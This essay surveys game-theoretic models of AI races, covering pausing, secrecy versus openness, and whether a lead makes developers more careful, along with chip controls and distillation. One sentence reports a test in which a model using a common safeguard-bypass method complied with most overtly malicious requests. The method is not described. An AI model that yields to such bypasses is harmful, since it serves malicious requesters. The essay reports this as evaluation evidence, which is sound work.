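| Level states | W = 1, σ = 0.1 | W = 1, σ = 0.2 | W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 |
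|---|---|---|---|
| C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C at which a state pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 | 5.9 |

Below the lower value, both states race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the two values is Trust, a stag hunt. Above the higher value is Safe Harmony, in which both states pause without needing any assurance. A fourth outcome, Subversion, can occur only when one state is ahead. With a lead of 0.2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader will pause once C reaches 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The rival will not join it until C reaches 3.6. Between those two values of C, the leader pauses and the rival tries to overtake it.

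These values are probably too low for a real moratorium. In the formulas somebody always wins, even when both states pause, so "pausing" amounts to building superintelligence with perfect safety. A working moratorium would delay that win and might prevent it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* covers this case by assigning both sides a payoff of 0 if nobody builds. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, a state whose rival pauses should pause too when the probability of doom is at least 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% if k is 1, 10% if k is 9, and 1% if k is 99. At a 15% risk, k must be at least about 5.7 to justify pausing, compared with 1.6 in Roussel and colleagues' model.

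The formula leaves out how bad losing the race would be, which matters only to a state that doubts its rival will pause.

### Why states might rush towards a disaster they expect

In Tan's model that doubt is a certainty. Two states are close to having AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it. AGI is worth V to the state that deploys first, at a cost of I. It works safely with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

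- for the leader, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − π)D.

The follower suffers the disaster just as the leader does. When a state deciding whether to go first compares these two payoffs, the term containing D is the same in both and cancels, leaving πV − I. The state deploys whenever V is greater than I/π, regardless of D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 1,000. A state's expected payoff is −130 if it deploys first and −200 if its rival does. Each state therefore prefers to go first, even though it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed. If D doubles, the payoffs fall to −330 and −400, but the advantage of going first is still 70. With D at 1,000, the rush begins when V reaches 12.5, but a state acting alone would not deploy until V reached 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", which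 widens as D increases.

Nuclear deterrence works differently from Tan's AGI race because a state that does not strike first can usually expect to survive. The harm a nuclear war would cause is therefore a reason to wait, and the more destructive the war would be, the stronger the deterrent. In the AGI race, waiting offers no such protection.

It would, however, if the rival waited too. Tan leaves that possibility out, but it is easy to add. Assume that if both states rush, each is equally likely to deploy first, and that if both wait, nothing happens:

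| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −200, −130 |
| **A rushes** | −130, −200 | −165, −165 |

This is a stag hunt, so Tan has shown that a rush can be an equilibrium however bad the disaster would be, but not that it is the only one. Tan deliberately leaves out the possibility that both sides hold back, treating a rival's acceleration as given once the race has begun. Tan contrasts this with the model of Abraham and colleagues, in which states decide whether to enter a race at all.

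The two views differ on what a "warning shot" would do, meaning an AI accident serious enough to frighten governments but not to destroy them. Tan expects it to have little effect, because D cancels out however high the governments estimate it to be. In the stag hunt, it could help if it convinced each government that the other was now frightened enough to wait. Tan would instead change the payoffs, for instance by guaranteeing the loser part of the prize. In the example above, the loser would have to get about 49% of the prize before the states waited as long as a planner acting for both would.

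### Why the models disagree

| | If one project holds back | Effect of a greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Its rival sees this and can respond | A higher hazard first makes pacing possible, then rules out racing |
| Roussel and colleagues | Its rival cannot respond, but the cautious project may still win | A costlier disaster first makes a joint pause worthwhile, then a lone one |
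| Tan | Its rival deploys | A costlier disaster changes nothing, but a likelier one makes states hold out for a larger prize |

Much of the disagreement is about whether holding back alone makes anybody safer. In Tan's model it does not, because the rival's AI is just as likely to fail. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is level with its rival and pauses alone still wins 18% of the time, and its AI is then safe. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12%. If C is large enough, even this small reduction is worth more than the prize. Safe Harmony therefore depends on a pausing state having some chance of beating a racing one, which is hard to believe if the pausing state has really stopped work.

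The other difference is whether a rival can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never start again, and the danger ends when both have stopped. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.10, and a hazard that rises with capability, both companies would gain by stopping together when the hazard reached 5% a year. Instead they continue until it reaches 15%, even though each can see at once whether the other has stopped. If one stopped earlier, the other would carry on alone and profit from its lead, and the first could do nothing about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, companies can resume, and the threat of doing so keeps both from breaking a pause. This suggests that a pause may be easier to sustain if the projects can end it.

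### Rivals who disagree about the danger

All three models assume that the rivals agree about the danger. So do Abraham and colleagues, who conclude that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risks outweigh the first-mover advantage. These conclusions may not hold if only one side perceives the risks.

Suppose two evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' model, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, disagree about how much damage a catastrophe would do. State A estimates it at 5 and state B at 1. B will race whatever A does, because its estimate is below 1.6. A would have joined a moratorium, but its estimate is too low for it to pause alone, so it races as well. If A's estimate rose to 10, it would pause while B raced, and the risk would fall only from 15% to 12%. One sceptical state can therefore keep a race going, and making the other state more worried does little to stop it.

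Rivals may instead agree about how bad a disaster would be but disagree about who is more likely to cause one. Tan notes that several heads of AI companies have justified their own part in the race by saying that others would be less careful. In the earlier example, suppose each state thinks that its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. The disaster no longer cancels out, because going first now seems to reduce the expected damage by 0.1 × 1,000. The advantage of going first therefore rises from 70 to 170, and if D doubles, it rises to 270. Each state would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it, to stop the other from doing so. Greater fear of a catastrophe then makes the race worse. Both states can reason this way, although they cannot both be right about whose AI is safer.

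*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have said only that it is not zero. At 10%, a joint pause makes sense to anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good. But a reader replied that a leader might hope to escape death from old age by building superintelligence soon, which would make winning worth far more to that leader than to the public.

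There is less evidence about governments. The same post says that Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control of AI, but that it is hard for an outsider to know what to make of this. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of a catastrophe is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes since 2023. These show that concern has spread, but not whether any government's estimate of C is nearer to 1 or to 10, and the model's predictions depend on that estimate.

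### Impatience and mistrust

A project that cares mostly about the next few years has less reason to hold back if the danger grows during the race, because it gives little weight to the later, more dangerous years. If the danger is constant, impatience makes no difference in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, since the discount rate r does not appear in either cutoff.

Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point for each year's worth of capability beyond the threshold. With α − β = 0.05, g = 0.4 and a discount rate of 10%, racing is as bad for a company as it would be under a constant hazard of 4.7%, which is above the 3% needed for pacing. At a discount rate of 25%, the equivalent constant hazard is only 2.4%, so the companies race even though the technology is just as dangerous.

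Even patient companies that agree about everything may end up in the wrong equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh's theory does not predict whether the companies will race or pace. *Racing to Ruin* makes some progress on this by supposing that each company might be irrational and never stop. In its main numerical example, racing leads to disaster after one year on average. If news of a rival's decision to stop takes an average of two years to arrive, the outcome depends on how likely each company thinks it is that its rival is rational. Below about 9%, they race until disaster strikes. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, the chance that two rational companies race forever falls quickly as each becomes more confident that the other is rational.

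A company needs little trust in its rival because it has little to lose by stopping. A company that stops when its rival never will gives up about a third of its expected payoff, but that payoff is already small. If both stop at once, each gets more than eight times what it would get from racing. With a less dangerous technology, a company would need to be much more confident that its rival would also stop.

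### Can companies stand in for states?

Fudenberg and Koh write about companies that maximize profits, and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government should find pacing more attractive in one respect, because it would lose far more than profits in a catastrophe.

But governments may also care more about their relative position. Catalini and colleagues define a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. They conclude that competition forces both states to invest too little in safety. Their formula has no term for catastrophe, so it cannot show whether fear of one would hold the states back.

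Fudenberg and Koh's model can give a rough answer. Stronger rivalry means that β is closer to α. States that care mainly about staying level gain almost nothing by racing together, so even a slight danger makes a joint slowdown worthwhile. With g = 0.4, α = 0.15 and β = 0.14, pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of only 0.6% a year. Racing also remains an equilibrium up to 9%, because each state still has as much reason as before to race if the other does. In this model, restraint can therefore be rational even between strong rivals, but it depends more on trust.

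The comparison fails if the race has a winner. Companies in the model keep earning profits however far behind they fall, but some governments may expect AGI to let the leader subdue its rivals. Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but they see this as a reason for restraint, because a state facing defeat might go to war to prevent it. Tan starts from a similar premise but argues against restraint, on the assumption that the rival will not wait.

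A state also has many decision-makers, whose interests can differ. Roussel and colleagues point out that the United States holds a presidential election every four years, and that an administration's short-term choices to keep power may conflict with the country's long-term interest. Such a government could behave like the company with the 25% discount rate, even if most of its citizens would prefer to wait.

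## Does secrecy make a race more or less likely?

Whether a project holds back from racing depends partly on what it knows about its rivals. A project can hide how capable its AI is, how it builds that AI and how it makes it safe, and it can reveal any one of these without the others. A company can announce that its newest system outperforms every rival's without explaining how it trained the system. It can publish a method for detecting dangerous behaviour without releasing the AI it tested the method on. A good reason for hiding one of these may not justify hiding the others.

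### Revealing capability

Armstrong and colleagues warned that knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but their model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption and find that the warning applies only to some races.

In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. Capabilities, safety levels, scores and payoffs work as they do in the 2013 model, but a state with the lower score can now win by luck. If state A's score exceeds state B's by d, A wins with probability

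1/(1 + e^(−md)).

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning. If m is 0, each state wins half the time whatever the scores. As m grows, the model approaches the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the new technology improves on an existing one.

Suppose enmity is 1 and both states know that they are equally capable. If one of them cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. A win is worth s and a loss is worth nothing, so this raises its expected payoff by mεs/4. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway and those wins are now riskier. The two effects cancel when s = 2/m. Both states therefore choose complete safety if m is 2 or less, but at m = 10 they choose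 a safety level of 0.2.

The same reasoning gives the risk of disaster when both states know how far apart they are:

| Gap in capability | m = 4 | m = 10 | Higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% | 0% |

Publicity is dangerous when it reveals that a race is close, but it helps when it reveals a wide gap. Luck makes a close race safer, because cutting corners gives a less certain advantage, but it makes a very unequal race more dangerous, because a reckless follower sometimes wins. With a gap of 1 and m = 10, the follower chooses a safety level of 0.11 and wins 11% of the time.

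If each state knows only its own capability, it cannot adjust to the gap between them. A weak state cuts safety because it is probably behind, even when its rival is so far ahead that it has almost no chance of catching up. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare public and private information by averaging over all the capabilities the states might have. With a maximum capability µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. As m falls, states in a close public race quickly become more careful, while states that cannot see their rivals' capabilities change their behaviour more slowly. One part of the 2013 finding still holds, namely that states that do not know even their own capability never face a higher risk than states that know only their own.

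A race can also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was using 0.4% of its GDP. If AI follows this pattern, rivals would do best to reveal their capabilities early but might do better to hide them near the end. They would also have to agree on when the end was near. Their choices depend on how decisive they believe the race to be, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can itself add to the danger.

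### Four Cold War cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. In one, Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". The Soviet leadership hoped the United States would give up if it thought it was far behind, but offered no proof. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

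When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, it publicly demonstrated its capability to a close rival, the United States. President Eisenhower had not made speed a high priority for the American satellite programme, but he reversed this after the launch. An American launch attempt failed in December 1957, and another succeeded the following month.

South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, who did not know how far behind they were. The last case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, most states accept that they are far behind the nuclear powers and agree not to build weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology.

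The model explains only part of the missile case. Fear of being behind can explain why the race started but not how large it became. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it knew that it was ahead. South Africa's secret was incomplete, since the United States was suspicious enough to embargo nuclear fuel. The four cases show that each of the model's mechanisms is plausible, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they cannot show how often each mechanism operates.

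### How quickly rivals see a project stop

A developer considering whether to stop needs to know how soon its rival will notice. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can each stop but never restart. When one stops, the other finds out after a random delay. Until then, the company that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger from its rival's research.

If each company is certain that the other is rational, racing forever is an equilibrium only when the average delay is longer than

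(λ − α + β)/(rα).

As before, λ is the yearly hazard, α and β are the effects on a company's profits of its own progress and its rival's, and r is the discount rate. In the main example, λ is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and r is 0.1, which gives 15 years. Rivals that trust each other to act sensibly could therefore escape an endless race even if news reached them slowly.

They would still stop too late, because each would prefer to stop second and so waits for the other. The extra time they are expected to spend racing is at most roughly proportional to the delay. At this hazard rate, each extra month of racing carries an 8% chance of disaster, so cutting the delay from a year to a month would be very valuable.

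Faster news can do harm when the companies doubt each other. Suppose each believes there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop:

| Average delay before a rival learns of a stop | Equilibrium outcome |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Rational companies may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | Both companies race until disaster |
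| Less than about 7 months | Racing forever is no longer certain, even between companies that doubt each other |

When news travels very slowly, two rational companies can stop on the same date because it is too risky for either to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less risky, so each company is tempted to keep racing until it hears that its rival has stopped. If both wait, neither ever stops. When news travels faster still, a company can risk stopping first because a rational rival will soon see this and stop too. If news takes a month on average, the chance that two rational companies race forever is at most 38%.

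In this example, the harmful range exists only if each company puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Above about 12%, there is no delay at which every equilibrium ends in disaster, though racing forever is still an equilibrium if news is slow. Below about 5%, even instant news does not help.

In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic takes the paper as a case for companies to share information openly if they hope to slow down. That conclusion holds across most of the model's range. Faster news does harm only in a narrow band of mistrust, where a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than no improvement.

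### How far internal AI runs ahead

Rivals and the public mostly judge a company by the systems it has released, which may not be its best. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Those abilities gave Anthropic an unusual reason for caution, so the delay may not be typical.

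Six weeks is long compared with the gaps between developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A hidden stage of six weeks is more than a third of a four-month lead. If two companies appear to be a month apart, a hidden stage of that length may mean that the one that seems behind is ahead.

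This uncertainty weakens restraint, because a longer deployment lag makes pacing harder to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh show in their later paper. Real races also fall somewhere between the public and private cases in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, because each company knows roughly where its rivals were a few weeks or months ago but has to guess where they are now.

### Publishing how the AI is built

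A project might catch up with a rival by learning its methods, but not by learning only that the rival is ahead. Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that publishing code and scientific findings would keep competitors closer together in the final stages of a race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front.

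A leader with close rivals loses the option of pausing. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the AI is finished. A developer that does this work might lose the lead to a less careful one. The leader also cannot keep its lead if it uses safety measures that weaken its AI, for instance by making it run a hundred times slower. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

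General openness may also speed up capability research more than safety research. Bostrom expects safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so a rule requiring everyone to publish would help them less.

One objection to secrecy is that it concentrates power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, notes that many people fear leaving the power to create AGI and determine its values in the hands of a few. Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but doubts that many powerful AI systems would keep one another in check. Systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw.

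Openness also lets outsiders look for mistakes. Bostrom thinks developers can more easily deceive themselves about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback about safety. Outside researchers could correct that bias, and may care more about the public good. This is a strong argument for giving outsiders access to a system, but a developer can give them access without publishing everything a rival would need to copy the system.

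Sharing might also make rivals less hostile, since a developer that expects to benefit from AI even if it loses has less reason to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.5. If sharing halves the lead, enmity must also halve to keep safety at 0.5. If enmity falls only to 0.6, safety drops to 0.33. Sharing know-how therefore makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity proportionally more than it reduces the lead.

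A leader can try to secure that effect by asking for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side values what it receives. The bargain resembles the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The pact answers Bostrom's worry only when the leader can share useful knowledge that does not also help the laggard build the forbidden technology. That may be harder with AI than with nuclear power, because the same AI methods often serve many purposes.

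If powerful AI is still far off, keeping findings secret now would achieve little, because they would probably spread before the final stage anyway. Bostrom considers starting open and closing later, but argues that a developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share the benefits.

### Sharing safety methods

Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, provided it does not reveal too much else. A catastrophe would harm everyone, so even a selfish project can gain by giving its rivals a better safety method. If the method also reduces the resources needed for safety, rivals have less to gain by neglecting safety.

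That condition can be hard to meet, because a method for making an AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product, and explaining the method may reveal how the developer trained the system. Rivals may also respond to a safer technology by using it sooner or more aggressively, as drivers with better brakes might drive faster. This risk compensation can offset some of the safety benefit. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to reduce its dangers.

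In Tan's model, if deployment costs 10, two states rush once the prize exceeds 10/π, where π is the probability that the AI is safe. If a shared method raises π from 0.8 to 0.9, that threshold falls from 12.5 to 11.1. States that would have rushed anyway now face half the risk, and the method causes a new rush only if the prize is between 11.1 and 12.5. Risk compensation is a small problem in this example, but it would be larger if rivals overestimated how much the method helped.

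### Calming a rival or alarming it

Secrecy about capability has one advantage, since a project that does not know a rival is close behind has less reason to rush. But Emery-Xu and colleagues' comparison probably makes secrecy look safer than it is. In their private-information case, each state knows the true range of capabilities its rival might have, so its guesses are right on average. In practice, the US Air Force overestimated Soviet missiles, and an exaggerated fear of a German bomb spurred on the Manhattan Project. A government that thinks falling behind would be ruinous has reason to plan for the worst case its intelligence allows, and secrecy means it can rule out fewer bad cases.

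Rivals may also read the same secrecy differently, even if both know equally little. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, from researcher Eric Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, points out that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

Secrets also leak. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, and Bostrom notes that staff carry ideas from one AI company to another. A project that relies on secrecy may therefore alarm its rivals without holding them back for long.

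The models that favour secrecy also leave out agreements, so information in these models can only change how recklessly rivals compete. When rivals can respond to each other, information also lets each hold back on the condition that the other does too. Secrecy about capability therefore makes most sense late in a close and decisive race between rivals with no hope of an agreement. The case for openness is stronger if an agreement is still possible.

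A project might get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by choosing what to disclose and to whom. Bostrom favours openness about a project's goals and governance, which can build trust without revealing technical details. He also mentions that a project could disclose its capabilities only to selected audiences. An independent evaluator could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed limit without telling its rivals how close the race was. Companies under the same government could probably accept this. Two hostile states would find it harder, because each would have to let an outsider into its most closely guarded programme and trust the outsider's report on the other's.

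## Does a longer lead make the leader more careful?

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader whose capability is public chooses more safety the further ahead it is. The same idea appears in AI policy as the argument that a developer can stop to test and repair its systems only if it is far ahead of its rivals. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Dario Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own AI safe and still be in front.

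A lead improves safety only if it lasts long enough to be useful and the leader spends the time on safety instead of getting further ahead. The follower must also not react to falling behind by taking bigger risks.

### Followers that give up

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, studied companies racing for a patent and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a race with two stages, where both companies speed up if the follower draws level. The follower therefore has less to gain from catching up, since doing so makes the race more expensive.

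The follower may even drop out. Economists call a lead that settles a race early *preemption*, and *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes when this happens. A follower stays in only if it can hope to become the favourite. If it has no way to jump ahead, it quits, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. AI developers can usually hope for such a jump, because a better training method may make up for a shortage of computing power.

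These results suggest that a long lead makes a race less intense, but they provide little evidence about safety, because the companies choose how much effort to make and not how much danger to accept. The leader also still works harder than the follower. In an earlier model, from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. An AI developer with a secure lead might likewise act as it would alone, which could still mean hurrying to earn revenue or bring forward medical advances.

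### Followers that gamble

A follower that cannot win by working harder may try to win by taking a risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when this happens. In their model, two states are developing a dangerous technology, and waiting gives them a chance to learn how to use it safely. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of rising one level each period. At level 3, it can deploy the technology without danger.

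A state at a lower level can wait, or it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, which causes a disaster with probability δ₀. A state at level 2 can also deploy the level-1 version, which it now understands better, at a smaller risk δ₁. If a deployment achieves nothing, the race goes on. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. In a disaster, both get −1.

Let p be the probability that deploying the level-1 version ends the race, whether by victory or by disaster. If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait, each wins half the time, so each expects −e/2. By deploying the level-1 version once, a state escapes that prospect with probability p but accepts a risk δ₁ of disaster. It gains by deploying if

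pe/2 > δ₁.

A laggard at level 1 can deploy only at the higher risk δ₀. If it is sure to lose by waiting, it expects −e, so it gambles if

pe > δ₀.

One of the paper's examples has δ₀ = 0.11 and δ₁ = 0.01. If p is 0.14, tied states deploy the safer version once enmity exceeds 0.14, and a laggard with no other hope gambles once enmity exceeds about 0.79. Its gamble has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and only a 3% chance of winning, but losing seems almost as bad to it as a disaster. With a 1% chance of learning in each period, the model gives these risks that the race will end in disaster:

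| | Enmity 0.1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states at level 2 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| One at level 2, one at level 1 | 0% | 7% | 41% |

When enmity between the rivals is high, the race becomes much safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete using a version of the AI that it understands. A leader may take more risk when it faces a reckless laggard, since winning quickly would stop the laggard from causing a disaster.

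In other cases a lead lowers the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.3, faster learning and a 30% risk from the most powerful version, the risk is about 4% if one state leads and 9% if they are tied. Neither state deploys anything while one is behind, and more often than not the leader masters the technology before the other catches up.

A laggard is most dangerous when it is hostile and only a little behind, and safest when it is so far behind that even a gamble would probably fail. If American and Chinese leaders each saw the other's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, a short American lead could be worse than a tie or a long lead. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns against manipulating the gap for this reason. In its model, greater enmity never makes the race safer, while the effect of a lead depends on several quantities that nobody can measure well, so reducing enmity may be the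 better policy.

### The case for chip controls

Arguing for a longer lead, Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China are level at every stage, the economic and military value of AI gives both a good reason to keep going. A law can bind all American companies at once, so that none falls behind by being careful, but no authority can bind two rival states in this way. Amodei accepted the common objection that if America slowed down alone, China would overtake it.

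A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Amodei expected to need some of both, but pointed out that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. Export controls on advanced chips avoid much of this problem because they slow the rival down.

A lead gained by speeding up can leave much less time for safety research than an equal lead gained by slowing a rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that if a developer doubles its speed, it replaces each generation of AI twice as quickly, so safety researchers have half as long to work with it. Suppose two countries would each take four years to reach a dangerous level of AI. If one doubles its speed, it gets there in two years, with a two-year lead. Even if it then spends six months on safety, its researchers have had two and a half years instead of four. If it instead keeps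 its original speed and chip controls delay its rival by two years, it gains the same lead and its researchers still have the full four years.

This comparison treats every month as equally useful. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers learn most from the most advanced systems and can also use them as assistants. Six months at the end might then be worth more than the 18 months lost earlier.

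Amodei thought the critical period would come between 2026 and 2030, so the controls would not have to work forever. He expected that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but that it would hardly matter by then. He also conceded that the plan might prove futile, and said that truly compelling evidence of danger could make cooperation with China more realistic.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) illustrates the argument with two scenarios. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying its models' abilities. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have time to set rules for AI. In the second, the United States does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Companies in both countries then feel pressure to release systems without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate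 for fear of falling behind.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since the controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. It also gives a reason to care who leads as well as by how much. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test of a common method of bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that American developers currently take more care over misuse, but not that a longer lead would make them more careful.

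### A lead of months, not years

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. Epoch AI gives a more precise figure, an average gap of four months, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The gap can stand in for the American lead because the best open-weight models are Chinese. It may overstate that lead, since Chinese companies have begun to keep their strongest models private. Leaving out the systems that American companies have not yet released pushes the measure toward understating it.

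On either estimate, the lead is far short of Amodei's two years. The six-month safety project that Bostrom imagined would outlast a four-month lead.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. An analysis cited by Anthropic projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

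The lead has been only months even though the largest sites differ roughly fourteenfold. One reason is that Chinese companies do not rely only on Huawei's chips. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. American controls cover the sale of chips but not their use over the internet from abroad.

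Catching up may also be easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so each advance takes the leader more resources than a follower needs to match it.

Anthropic expects the advantage in computing power to matter more as AI takes over AI research. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which make the chips more productive. If that is right, tighter controls could turn a lead of months into one of years. But this is a forecast, and the present gap in models is much smaller than one would expect from the gap in chips.

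### How a lead leaks away

A follower can also make progress by learning from the leader's models. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the most useful answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a model made by Alibaba.

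Distillation suits a developer with few chips because it can reuse an expensive answer many times. However, the student model cannot learn everything the teacher model can do, and training it still takes computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Distillation is common and not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Sources disagree about how much it has helped China. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The review shows that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't establish how many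 months of progress distillation has provided. Both sides also have an interest in their answer, since the American account supports tighter restrictions and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit.

The answer affects how safely a leader could slow down. If Chinese developers depend mainly on distillation, their progress should slow once they have learned what they can from the leader's latest public model. The leader would then lose less of its lead by pausing than the current gap implies. If they depend mainly on their own research, they will keep advancing while the leader waits. The official's view therefore supports both tougher action against distillation and more confidence that America could safely pause.

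Theft is a more serious threat because it could close the gap at once. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gets the whole model, not just a sample of its answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three. A thief would still need the skill and the chips to run and improve the stolen model, so chip controls would keep some of their value after a theft.

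Better security also has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that intense surveillance and computers cut off from the internet could put off talented researchers, while moving everything to one place would make a project easier to attack. A lead that is likely to be lost through leaks may also encourage haste. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that a state with a temporary advantage has a reason to take greater risks to use it before its rival catches up.

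### Would a long lead provoke the rival?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for seeking a lead also make it dangerous to hold one. If China expected superintelligence to give America a decisive military advantage, it might attack data centres or chip factories before an American project was finished.

They consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and America would have no need to. America might keep its project secret, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back from attacking because it still expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that America had no time to spare for safety. If they are right, any lead long enough to be useful would also provoke an attack.

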